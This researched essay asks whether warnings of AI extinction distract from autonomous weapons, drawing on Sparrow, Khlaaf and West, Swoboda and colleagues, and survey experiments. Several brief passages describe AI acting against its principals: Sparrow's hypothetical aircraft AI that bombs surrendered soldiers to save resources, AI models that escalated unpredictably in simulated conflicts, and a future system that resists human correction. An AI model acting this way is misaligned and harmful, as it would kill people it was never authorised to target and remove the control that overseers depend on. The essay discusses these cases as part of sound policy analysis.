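# Do Warnings of AI Catastrophe Distract from the Harms of Autonomous Weapons?

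## What are the two concerns, and what would crowding out look like?

Once activated, autonomous weapon systems select and attack targets without further human intervention. Armed forces have used simple kinds for decades, and artificial intelligence (AI) now lets such weapons recognise a wider range of targets. Existential risk from AI is the possibility that AI causes human extinction or a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Many of the same governments, researchers and campaigners discuss both. In 2023 warnings of extinction became front-page news, and critics objected that such talk takes attention from weapons that already kill people. Others think the warnings draw attention to those weapons. The dispute is partly about which danger deserves more concern and partly about the factual question of whether more attention to one means less for the other.

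### Autonomous weapons and targeting software

*Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross, defines these weapons by how they work. After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors pick up heat, light, movement, shape or radar signals. When the readings match a stored "target profile", such as the radar signature of a type of vehicle, the weapon strikes. The person who activated it does not know exactly which object will trigger the strike, or when or where. The definition does not require AI, and it covers landmines and some ship-defence guns that shoot down incoming missiles. Autonomous navigation does not qualify a weapon, nor does the ability to lock on to a target that a person has already picked.

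Most autonomous weapons in service attack missiles, radars or warships, in places without civilians, and a human supervisor can usually stop them. Soldiers launch the Israeli Harpy, for example, towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles until somebody switches on a radar, then flies into the radar. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University who supports a ban on autonomous weapons, described the Harpy in a Jacobin interview, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026).

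A more recent example is less clear-cut. On 6 July 2026 Russian drones attacked a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), an independent Russian news site's summary of a New York Times investigation, lists the grounds for thinking that the drones were autonomous. They had cameras but no antennas, and about six flew together without transmitting a radio signal. Each carried a small Nvidia computer, and Ukrainian experts who examined the code said it showed which kinds of target the drone had been trained to recognise. The operator apparently chose the site, and the drone then selected its final target there, such as a propane tank. CNN Brasil's *Drone russo guiado por IA mata três civis em ataque na Ucrânia* (2026) adds that the drone hit a wall and exploded before it reached its target, scattering shrapnel.

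Ukrainian officials supplied most of this evidence, and Ukraine is a party to the war. They showed reporters the wreckage of two similar drones, but the published article does not include the wreck of the one that killed the three people. In the Jacobin interview, Sparrow also doubted that the drone was fully autonomous, because a person had chosen both the petrol station and the kind of object to hit. It probably still counts as an autonomous weapon under the ICRC's definition, though only narrowly, since no person picked the particular tank.

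Unlike autonomous weapons, AI decision-support systems propose targets or plans to people, who formally make the decision to attack. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, Blanchard and Bruun (2025) divide targeting into four phases: setting goals, finding and listing targets, carrying out the attack, and assessing the result. Autonomous weapons operate only in the third phase. Decision-support systems can contribute to all four, though their use in the first is still mostly an aspiration. Some hardware can work either way. The American Patriot missile system has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which it engages the target by itself.

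The best-known recent case of decision support is the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026, the opening day of the US-Israeli war on Iran. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The article also cites a Bloomberg report that Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting system, had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision, but the Pentagon had not published its inquiry when he spoke in October. Chennamkulath's *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* (2026) traces the error to an intelligence record that nobody had adequately updated after the site changed. Officials involved in the inquiry also blamed staffing cuts and over-reliance on AI, according to Erfan's *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian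 School That Killed 123 Children* (2026), published in a partisan newsletter that also draws on Bloomberg. Outlook India reported in September 2026 that Palantir, the company behind Maven, said there was no evidence that its software was at fault.

### Three harms

An **accountability gap** exists when no one can fairly be held responsible for a harm that a weapon caused. The best-known version of the idea is in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* (2007), which starts from the premise that fighting justly requires that someone can be held responsible for every death in war. Sparrow writes that an army that drops this condition treats its enemies like vermin and denies grieving relatives an account of who killed and why. Dropping it also makes war crimes impossible to prosecute.

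Sparrow then imagines an aircraft, controlled by a sophisticated AI, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The AI does this for a reason and not because of a malfunction. Perhaps it calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war-crimes charge, and Sparrow asks who should face it when an AI made the decision.

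The programmers are the first candidates for blame. Sparrow agrees that they are responsible if they were negligent. But if they warned the army that the system might attack the wrong targets, whoever deployed it anyway accepted the risk. A deeper problem is that machines that learn from experience can make choices their programmers neither predicted nor controlled. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

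Armed forces usually prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible. If artillery shells land off target, the officer who gave the order to fire is held responsible for the deaths, and one could treat autonomous weapons the same way. Sparrow accepts this as long as "autonomous" means only "somewhat unpredictable". He argues that the analogy fails once the machine really chooses its own targets. The officer's orders then influence what the machine does but don't determine it, so it becomes unfair to punish the officer for the machine's choice.

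Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible either. Holding someone responsible means thinking that person a proper object of punishment, and punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that other people take seriously. Dismantling a robot would not do that. A machine that could suffer in this way would be a moral person, and sending it to die would be as grave as sending a soldier, which would defeat the purpose of using machines. Sparrow compares machines that are autonomous but not moral persons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control but understand too little to bear the blame.

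The argument is more limited than people often suppose. Sparrow wrote in 2007 that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray. On that reasoning, the officer who sent the Zaporizhzhia drone is responsible for the deaths, and a responsibility gap arises only with much more capable systems. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, rejects the conclusion even for those systems, arguing that the military chain of command can distribute responsibility among the people in it. The ICRC's legal position also leaves humans accountable. In its view, a person always makes the decision to launch and must judge in advance whether every strike the weapon might make would be lawful.

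If knowingly taking a risk is enough to deserve blame for whatever follows, an officer who releases an unpredictable weapon has no excuse. Sparrow replies that this rule protects the enemy but is unjust to the officer. Even when a human makes the final decision, it can be unclear who is to blame. Sparrow describes a fighter pilot who relies on a computer to label aircraft as friend or foe, and asks whether the pilot is to blame when the label is wrong. The same question arises about the Minab strike, whoever approved it.

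**Targeting bias** means errors in identifying targets that fall more heavily on some groups than others. If recognition software learns from examples in which most fighters are young men, it may treat being a young man as evidence of being a fighter, and its mistakes will then fall mostly on young male civilians. Blanchard and Bruun list this bias, usually by gender or race, among the known weaknesses of military AI.

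In an autonomous weapon, an error can lead directly to an attack. Sensors register a person, the software wrongly matches that person to a profile, and the weapon strikes unless something prevents it. With a decision-support system, as Blanchard and Bruun point out, the same error does harm only if a human accepts and acts on it. The value of this safeguard in practice depends on how much checking the human does, and people tend to trust a machine's output over their own judgement, a habit known as automation bias.

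A reported case from Gaza shows how weak the safeguard can become. In April 2024 the magazine +972 published Israeli intelligence officers' accounts of Lavender, a system that marked Palestinians as suspected militants. The officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to confirm the target was male, although they knew the system was wrong in roughly one case in ten. Such a check catches women marked by mistake but misses civilian men. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and described the tool as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

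Not every wrongful death results from bias. Shrapnel killed the people in Zaporizhzhia, and an outdated record apparently led to the Minab strike. An investigator needs error rates for different groups to show bias, and armed forces seldom publish them.

**The lowered threshold for using force** is the tendency to attack more readily because machines make attacking cheaper, faster or safer for the attacker. A government deciding whether to fight weighs what it hopes to gain against what it expects to lose, and it gives heavy weight to its own soldiers' lives, since voters may turn against leaders who lose them. If machines take the soldiers' place, the government may accept an attack it would once have rejected, even though the danger to the people under attack has not changed. Sparrow noted in 2007 that armed forces wanted uncrewed aircraft partly to avoid politically unacceptable casualties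 and partly because they expected such aircraft to cost less.

The American air campaign in Libya in 2011 shows how safety for one side can weaken a restraint on war. The War Powers Resolution, a 1973 US law, limits how long a president may keep forces in "hostilities" without congressional consent. When the limit passed, the Obama administration told Congress that the Libyan operation did not amount to hostilities. Its reasons included the absence of American ground troops and of any serious threat of American casualties. Humans flew those aircraft, on board or remotely, so the case illustrates the effect of safety, not of autonomy itself.

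Autonomy makes weapons faster and cheaper. A weapon that needs no radio link still works when the enemy jams the signal, and one operator can launch many. The Nvidia computers in the Russian drones cost only a few hundred dollars each. Ruberry (2026), in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians*, reports that Nvidia does not sell them in Russia but resale markets supply them.

This harm is the hardest of the three to document, because nobody can observe the wars that governments would have avoided if their soldiers had been at risk. Sparing soldiers is also a benefit in itself. Defenders of uncrewed weapons add that a commander with no crew in danger can wait and look again before firing.

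### The talks in Geneva

Governments discuss autonomous weapons mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The parties add a protocol for each type of weapon, such as the 1995 protocol banning blinding lasers. Informal expert meetings on autonomous weapons ran from 2014 to 2016, according to dig.watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The parties then set up the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017. States outside the treaty, international organisations and campaign groups may also attend. The group has been drafting elements of a possible international instrument in a document called the rolling text, but has not settled whether the instrument would be binding.

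The CCW's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement, as the Associated Press explained in ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). At the review conference that ended on 21 November 2026, seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a set of rules. Russia blocked formal negotiations, according to Stanciuc's *You cannot hold a machine accountable* (2026), and the parties agreed to go on "elaborating" a possible accord until 2028. The consensus rule makes it harder to measure attention by official results, because a weak final text may reflect one government's objection even when most of the others care a great deal.

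### Warnings of catastrophe

Catastrophic framing is a way of talking about AI that presents it mainly as a threat of extinction, loss of human control or mass death. It differs from existential risk, which is a possible event. People can believe in the risk but seldom use the framing, and campaigners can apply the framing to weapons.

The framing reached a mass audience in 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The letter listed the loss of control of human civilisation among the dangers, and tens of thousands of people eventually signed it. In May the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in San Francisco, released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global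 priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it.

Both documents leave out autonomous weapons. Jacobin made the critics' complaint in September 2026, during a new round of alarm, when it introduced the Sparrow interview with a reminder that AI weapons are killing people now. Yet the two camps overlap. Max Tegmark, a founder of the Future of Life Institute, was among those who criticised the Geneva conference in November 2026 for agreeing only to more talk.

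### Displacement, reinforcement, independence

There are three competing hypotheses about how catastrophic framing affects attention to the harms of autonomous weapons. Under displacement, or crowding out, it reduces that attention. Under reinforcement, it increases it. Under independence, attention to these harms depends on other things, such as wars, and would have been much the same without the warnings. "Attention" can mean what the public worries about, what people read and search for, where money and staff go, or what officials put on agendas and into texts, so each hypothesis needs a separate prediction for each of these.

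| Level | Displacement predicts | Reinforcement predicts | Independence predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who read extinction warnings worry less about autonomous weapons than similar people who did not | They worry more | No difference |
| News and search interest | Articles and searches about the weapons fall when extinction coverage surges | They rise along with it | They follow battlefield events |
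| Money and staff | Funders move grants and people from weapons work to extinction work | Donors who fear extinction also pay for weapons work | Weapons budgets follow disarmament donors and wars |
| Official agendas and texts | Weapons lose meeting time or clauses as extinction enters | Officials add meetings or clauses on weapons because of the warnings | Military interests and procedural rules decide |

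Whether warnings of AI catastrophe crowd out concern about autonomous weapons may differ between individuals and funders. A person can worry about both, but money a foundation spends on one is not available for the other.

Even looking at a single level can mislead. Suppose a parliamentary committee spends 100 hours a year on AI, 30 of them on autonomous weapons. When extinction warnings arrive, the committee gives them a fifth of its AI time and splits the rest among the older subjects in the same proportions as before. The table shows what happens if the total stays at 100 hours and if it grows to 150.

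| | Before | Fixed total | Growing total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk | 0 hours | 20 hours | 30 hours |
| Autonomous weapons | 30 hours | 24 hours | 36 hours |
| Other AI subjects | 70 hours | 56 hours | 84 hours |
| All subjects | 100 hours | 100 hours | 150 hours |
| Weapons' share | 30% | 24% | 24% |

The weapons' share falls from 30% to 24% in both versions. If the total is fixed, members spend six fewer hours on weapons, which is displacement in the plain sense, but if the total grows, they spend six more. Someone who knew only the shares couldn't tell the two cases apart. Even with a fixed total, weapons need not lose time, because members could have taken all 20 hours from the other subjects and left weapons with 30.

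Whether the warnings crowded out weapons depends on why the committee grew. If the warnings brought the additional 50 hours, they also gave weapons six more hours than before, which is reinforcement. But if the committee would have expanded anyway and kept weapons at their old share of 30%, weapons would have had 45 hours, so the warnings displaced nine. The meeting records would look the same in both cases.

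Outside events make the comparison harder still. Suppose that a war breaks out in the same year and the fixed committee adds 20 hours of emergency sessions on drones. Weapons get 44 hours, up from 30, so the warnings seem to have helped even though they took six hours away. A product launch can mislead in the other direction. If a popular chatbot appears, members may move 10 of the weapons hours to cheating in schools, while the same chatbot makes talk of extinction newsworthy. Extinction hours then rise as weapons hours fall, which makes it look as if the warnings crowded out weapons, when the chatbot caused both changes. To separate these causes, a researcher needs a comparison group, such as a similar committee that lived through the same war and the same launch without hearing the warnings, or an experiment that randomly assigns who reads them.

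## Why would talk of catastrophe draw attention from autonomous weapons, or towards them?

In June 2023, a month after the one-sentence statement on extinction, the editors of *Nature* called for an end to talk of "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already doing harm. Huw Price, a Cambridge philosopher who wrote a rejoinder, considered *Nature* the most influential publication to take this line. As Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the editors compared the warnings to a magician's sleight of hand that distracts from the real issues. They also thought that picturing AI as all-powerful helps technology companies by attracting investment and weakening the case for regulation.

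The editors also had a military worry. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025), which examines the editorial, summarises the worry as the claim that doom talk pushes countries to compete over AI, which raises the risk of catastrophic conflict fought with new AI-powered weapons. This is a different complaint from the sleight of hand. If warnings of extinction speed up an arms race, autonomous weapons may kill more people even while newspapers write about them more than ever. That harm would come from governments' fear of falling behind rather than from neglect of the weapons, so it would not count as displacement.

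Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), both of the Oxford Internet Institute, made the simpler complaint shortly after Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left Google to warn about the technology. They urged people to notice when science fiction is posing as science and to attend to the problems of today. The essay *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), on the site of the AI teaching group fast.ai, centred on the difference between important and urgent. It argued that if the people who signed the extinction statement believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, the company heads among them should shut down their data centres at once. The essay expressed doubt that most signatories believed this.

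These critics seldom wanted to talk about autonomous weapons instead. Swoboda and colleagues sum up the critics' main concerns as misinformation, invasions of privacy and algorithmic bias. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch, which has campaigned against autonomous weapons since 2012, gave much the same list when she argued in 2023 for a focus on known problems. Autonomous weapons therefore compete for attention not only with extinction but also with chatbot bias and online privacy, which critics of doom talk promote.

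### The argument applied to targeting

In *Mind the Gap*, Khlaaf, West and Whittaker (2024) argue that American policy focused narrowly on whether AI models might help somebody build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, a danger they considered hypothetical. Meanwhile, companies were offering the same models to armed forces for surveillance and targeting. Khlaaf and West work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, and Whittaker heads the messaging service Signal.

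They say this fixation determined which rules governments wrote. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, told developers to report any model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, or 10²³ if it learned mainly from biological sequences. Other proposals would have stopped developers from publishing model weights, the learned numbers that make a model work. Neither measure does much about targeting. Almost no model had crossed the general threshold when they wrote, and an army can adapt a smaller commercial model with its own data. Keeping the weights secret does not help much because attackers can recover training data and some of a model's parameters just by sending it queries.

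Their examples of what the rules missed come mostly from sales pitches. Microsoft had suggested that images from OpenAI's picture generator DALL-E could help Pentagon computers see battlefields better. Primer Technologies, a defence contractor, advertised software that writes targeting reports from publicly available information, which in wartime is full of rumour and deception. Their main worry is personal data. They want developers to remove it from training sets, and armed forces to keep their systems separate from commercial models. Commercial models learn from enormous quantities of personal data, and information that companies gathered to sell advertising can also help someone find and follow a person.

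Defense One (2024), a news site on military affairs, opened its report on the paper with the danger of targeting bias, in which bad data would put more civilians on target lists. Khlaaf and West later gave two examples from Gaza, both from press reports. Israeli forces used AI models to transcribe and translate intercepted conversations, although such models are notably weak in Arabic. Israeli forces also estimated how many civilians were near a target by counting mobile phones connected to nearby masts. That method misses anyone whose phone is off or has a flat battery, and it misses children most of all, because they may have no phone.

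*Mind the Gap* gives good evidence that the 2023 rules left out targeting software. The evidence that fear of biological and nuclear misuse caused the omission is much weaker. Governments have their own reasons to exempt their armies from rules for companies, and they might have done so even without those fears. The paper is also mainly about decision-support systems, not autonomous weapons, and it acknowledges that its deadliest cases, including Lavender, are not built on commercial general-purpose models.

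### Does fear of extinction speed up military AI?

Khlaaf and West (2025) make a more serious charge than neglect in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations use speculative "existential" risks, and the fear of losing a race to China, to justify putting AI into military use quickly and under weaker safety standards.

Khlaaf and West compare AI with nuclear engineering. Chauncey Starr, who worked on the Manhattan Project and later on civil nuclear power, helped found formal risk analysis during the arms race with the Soviet Union. Starr recommended that nuclear power cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people. Starr thought engineers should calculate such risks, and a democratic society, through its representatives and regulators, should decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and West complain that with AI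 the engineers are doing both.

They also think AI laboratories have stripped safety terms of their meaning. In the nuclear industry or in defence, a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a particular system is acceptably safe for a particular use. AI laboratories have used the term for arguments that a model will not undermine human oversight or cause a large-scale catastrophe, often without any figure for how much failure is tolerable. An officer told that a targeting tool has a safety case may therefore assume it has passed tests that nobody ran. A standard engineering scale sets four levels of reliability for protective systems, from at most one failure in ten demands to at most one in ten thousand. Lavender, which its users said was wrong about one time in ten, would be at the bottom edge of that scale, though engineers designed the scale for safety equipment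 and not for choosing whom to bomb.

The argument about vocabulary is plausible, and it means catastrophic framing could do harm even if it distracts no one. The link between fear of extinction and military haste is weaker. One of the paper's examples is a February 2025 speech in which US vice-president JD Vance said that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. Vance was dismissing safety concerns, not citing extinction as a reason to hurry. The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked companies to slow down. Some people do both warn of extinction and urge America to keep its lead. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, signed the extinction statement in 2023 and in January 2025 co-wrote one of the articles on keeping that lead that Khlaaf and West criticise. But most of their evidence concerns talk of a race with China, and people can and do talk about that race without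 mentioning extinction.

*"AI Ethics" Discourse Ignores Its Deadliest Use*, an essay by an AI researcher in Current Affairs, offers another explanation for the silence. It argues that discussions of AI ethics dwell on disobedient machines and on "bad actors" who never seem to include the US Department of Defense. The writer attributes this partly to money, since the department spent more than $3 billion on basic research in 2022 and researchers who depend on its grants are unlikely to list killing among the possible harms of their work. The writer attributes the rest to ideology, because Silicon Valley sees American companies as the good side, and a story about rogue superintelligence flatters the people who claim to be guarding against it.

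If this is right, extinction warnings do not cause most of the neglect. Military money and national loyalty would keep researchers quiet about weapons whether or not anybody feared superintelligence, as we would expect if extinction warnings had no effect on attention to autonomous weapons. The same researcher also finds the same gap in work on biased chatbots and medical diagnosis, neither of which has anything to do with extinction.

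### The distraction argument, premise by premise

Swoboda and colleagues set out the general argument in formal steps so that they can test each one. Most of them are philosophers at European universities, but the second author, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and so has an interest in the result. The paper discloses his affiliation, and readers can check its reasoning.

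They reconstruct the argument from two premises. The first is that discussion of existential risk has four effects, and the second is that if it has those effects, it distracts from the real harms that AI causes today. The conclusion follows if both are true. For each effect, they ask whether it happens, whether talk of existential risk causes it, and whether it would take attention from present harms.

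| Claimed effect | Does it happen? | Does talk of existential risk cause it? | Would it distract from present harms? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More hype and investment | Yes. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion | No evidence. ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the money and the fear | Not shown. More money could support work on both |
| Technology executives dominate policy debates and ask to regulate themselves | Partly. They are prominent, but academics and civil society take part too | Probably not. Executives had money and power before | It could |
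| Companies steer public debate towards future risks | Little evidence. Google apologised for a present failure, its biased image generator | Doubtful. OpenAI allegedly used staff agreements to restrict talk of risks altogether | To some extent, if the talk is abstract and plays down present harms |
| Politicians write laws about future AI | Mostly not. California passed laws on deepfakes | The evidence points the other way. California's governor vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk | In principle |

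The paper argues that the second premise is also weak, because attention to one danger does not always reduce attention to another, and a danger as broad as extinction can lead people to consider many ways AI might go wrong. It accepts that some trade-offs are real. For instance, a person who worries about present harms may want developers to clean biased training data, while a person who worries about extinction may think this does nothing about the larger danger. The paper concludes that the claims behind the argument are "largely unsupported", though someone may still find evidence for them.

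Little of the paper's evidence concerns weapons. To show that politicians still attend to present harms, Swoboda and colleagues point to Biden's executive order, which addressed bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs. Khlaaf and colleagues point to the same order to show that politicians ignored targeting. Both can be right, because an order can address many present harms and still leave out those of military AI. So even if warnings of catastrophe haven't distracted politicians from bias or fraud, they may have distracted them from weapons. The Californian veto can also be read in two ways. Governor Gavin Newsom objected that a bill aimed at the largest models might miss the risks of smaller, specialised ones, and the software that recognises a propane tank from a drone is small and specialised.

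The reconstruction also omits the military part of the Nature editorial, although the paper's summary mentions it. Suppose we add a fifth effect, that extinction warnings make governments race to build military AI, and ask the same three questions. Governments are certainly competing over military AI, but the causal claim looks doubtful because talk of a race predates the warnings of 2023. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen, 2022) described such a race in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, citing China's 2017 national AI plan and a US commission's fear that America would lose its predominance. An arms race would also probably give journalists and diplomats more reason to talk about weapons, rather than distract them.

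### What the two dangers have in common

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen also provide the main basis for the opposite argument, that worry about extinction draws attention to autonomous weapons. They want existential risk researchers to focus more on existing AI, and they use the idea of an existential risk factor, which the philosopher Toby Ord popularised. A risk factor makes an existential catastrophe more likely without being one itself. The usual example is a war between great powers, which might lead the combatants to use nuclear or biological weapons.

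Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen hypothesize that governments that believe they are in a race over AI would cooperate less, take fewer safety precautions and feel pressure to invest in lethal autonomous weapons. The rivalry would also make armed conflict between them more likely, and such a conflict could grow into the kind of war that Ord had in mind. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen attach no probabilities to this hypothesis, but if they are right, someone who cares only about human survival still has a reason to care about autonomous weapons.

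The lowered threshold for using force also connects autonomous weapons with catastrophe. When machines on both sides react faster than officers can confer, a small incident can grow before anybody decides that it should. Khlaaf and colleagues are impatient with hypothetical dangers, but they cite a study in which off-the-shelf AI models in simulated conflicts often escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and they worry about the same thing happening between nuclear-armed states. Khlaaf and West even write that military AI brings "existential risks that are very real and present", using the vocabulary of the people they criticise.

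Concern for human control also links the two issues. Supporters of a ban on autonomous weapons want a person to make each decision to kill, and people who fear superintelligence want humans to be able to stop or correct an AI system. Some sceptics about extinction see the link too. Swoboda and colleagues discuss an argument by Blake Richards and others that humanity will have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, including by refusing it control of weapons of mass destruction. On that view, governments should do everything they can to prevent autonomous weapons of that kind, whatever they think about superintelligence. Brauner and Chan (2023) argued more generally in TIME magazine, under the title *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, that dealing with AI's current problems could help to prevent extinction.

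But "loss of control" covers two different situations. A drone's operator loses control when the radio link fails and the drone chooses its own target, such as a propane tank. In the extinction scenario, humanity permanently loses control to a system that resists correction. One rule can sometimes address both. Allowing only people to launch nuclear weapons would guard against an algorithm that acts too quickly today and against a hostile system later. But a reporting rule that starts at 10²⁶ operations would not cover the few-hundred-dollar computers in the Russian drones, and a ban on those drones would do nothing about a dangerous model in a data centre. The same rules are more likely to address both problems for the most destructive weapons than for cheap drones like the one that exploded in Zaporizhzhia.

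In a rejoinder to Nature, Price, a former academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, asks why people cannot care about both short-term and long-term risks. The rejoinder grew out of Price and Connelly (2023), *Nature and the Machines*. Price argues that decisions made now constrain later ones, so rules for present systems will shape what governments can do about future ones. Price accepts that time and money are limited, but sees this as a reason for researchers on both kinds of risk to work together and avoid wasteful specialisation.

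Price's main principle is that the bigger the possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before people should take it seriously. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, killing seven people, NASA's managers put the chance of a catastrophic failure at about 1 in 100,000, while its engineers put it nearer 1 in 100. With eight billion lives at stake, Price would want a far lower risk, and suggests commercial aviation's record of about one serious accident in ten million flights as a very rough upper limit. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who want to set the danger aside.

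This is a good reply to anyone who thinks extinction unworthy of discussion, but it does not protect funding for work on the harms of autonomous weapons, and may even threaten it. Suppose a foundation believes there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will kill everyone. The expected toll is eight million deaths, far more than anyone attributes to autonomous weapons so far. If the foundation ranked causes by expected deaths alone, it would move its money from weapons to extinction, which is the displacement critics fear. Price does not recommend this, and a foundation might well decide that a grant achieves more in the smaller field. But weighing dangers by their size will not, by itself, keep both on the agenda.

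### What each argument takes for granted

Warnings of catastrophe draw attention from autonomous weapons only if the two subjects compete for the limited attention of the same people. This is most plausible where a few officials handle everything to do with AI and national security, as with the American orders that Khlaaf and colleagues discuss. Arms-control diplomats in Geneva, however, are different people from the engineers who test chatbots for knowledge of pathogens, and few of those engineers would take up the law of targeting if they stopped that work.

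Newspapers have limited space, but topics other than extinction can crowd out autonomous weapons. In *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (The Spectator, September 2026), a commentator complained that the killings in Zaporizhzhia had received "a few paragraphs in a few places". By the writer's own unscientific count, British media had carried 156 articles about hosepipe bans on the same weekend.

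That commentator opened an article about the greatest threat to mankind with the Russian drone, so at least one person who fears AI on a grand scale linked that fear to autonomous weapons, as reinforcement requires. Two weeks later Nick French opened the Sparrow interview in Jacobin with the same killings, but to make the critics' point. Both writers told their readers about the drone. French's introduction shows a form of reinforcement that theories about shared themes don't cover. Talk of doom annoys people, and they respond by writing about weapons.

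In the interview, Sparrow was glad that people were drawing attention to such weapons but did not think the drone could do anything very new. An American anti-ship missile, for example, already picks the most valuable ship in an enemy group by itself. The new elements seemed to be that Russia had used such a drone, with a widely available chip, and that civilians had died. Sparrow expects machines to make more and more targeting decisions unless people band together to stop it. These answers suggest that the deaths prompted the coverage, as we would expect if the two subjects drew attention independently, and that talk of catastrophe then gave some writers a reason to return to the story.

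Shared themes can also fail to draw attention to autonomous weapons, or can mislead people about them. Somebody whose idea of dangerous AI comes from films about killer robots may look at a Harpy, or at a database that produces names of targets, and see nothing to worry about. The AI Now Institute goes too far when it says, in introducing its work on the subject, that discussion of AI safety "remains silent" on military uses, since in September 2026 the Future of Life Institute released a podcast episode called *Can Humans Still Control AI-Assisted Kill Chains?*, with Katrina Manson, a journalist who covers military AI. The episode shows that the organisation made the link, but not that its listeners did or that they would otherwise have heard less about targeting.

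Neither argument shows how often these effects occur, so people who accept the reasoning on both sides can still disagree about the result. In a review, *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) call the distraction question contested. They contrast the claim that influential policy agendas hide documented harms with survey experiments by Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in which headlines about existential risk did not reduce readers' concern about immediate harms. They point out that findings about individual readers don't settle what institutions fund, discuss and regulate. To test the claim in *Mind the Gap*, a researcher would need to know whether the officials who wrote the 2023 order considered targeting software, and why they left it out. To test reinforcement, it would help to know whether people who become interested in AI through fear of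 extinction go on to read about autonomous weapons or give money to campaigns against them.

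## Do people who read about AI catastrophe worry less about present harms?

The main evidence on how individual readers respond to warnings of extinction comes from Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. The title of their paper says that existential risk narratives "do not distract" from AI's immediate harms. That is a little stronger than the published results, which show no consistent distraction and do not cover weapons separately.

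### Three experiments with headlines

Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. Study 1 had 3,000 American participants, Study 2 had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and Study 3 had 4,800 Americans. Participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to answer research surveys, and nobody took part twice.

In each study, one group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity's survival. A second group read five about AI's immediate problems, a third read five about its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

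Participants in Study 1 then rated how likely it was that AI "will cause or be capable of causing" various harms, a measure Hoes and Gilardi call capability. They later thought it mixed up two questions, so in Study 2 they asked separately how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be if it happened. Study 3 used all three measures. None of them measures worry directly, though the question about impact probably comes closest.

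The table shows how the existential headlines changed these ratings.

| What people rated | Study | Scale | Change | p-value | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | below 0.01 | 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 | below 0.01 |
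| | 3 | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.27 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.03 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.59 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 2 | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | below 0.01 | 0.051 |
| | 3 | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.45 | 0.67 |

A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large by chance if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a result significant when its p-value is below 0.05, so about one in twenty tests of a treatment with no effect will produce a significant result. Hoes and Gilardi registered 27 hypotheses in advance for Study 2 alone. If none of the predicted effects were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 75% chance of at least one significant result. Adjusted p-values are higher to account for this, so a result has to be stronger to count as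 significant.

After adjustment, the headlines clearly made people think AI was more capable of causing existential harm, at least on the five-point scale. For immediate harms, only the rise in Study 1 remains significant. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harms are positive, whereas displacement would make them negative.

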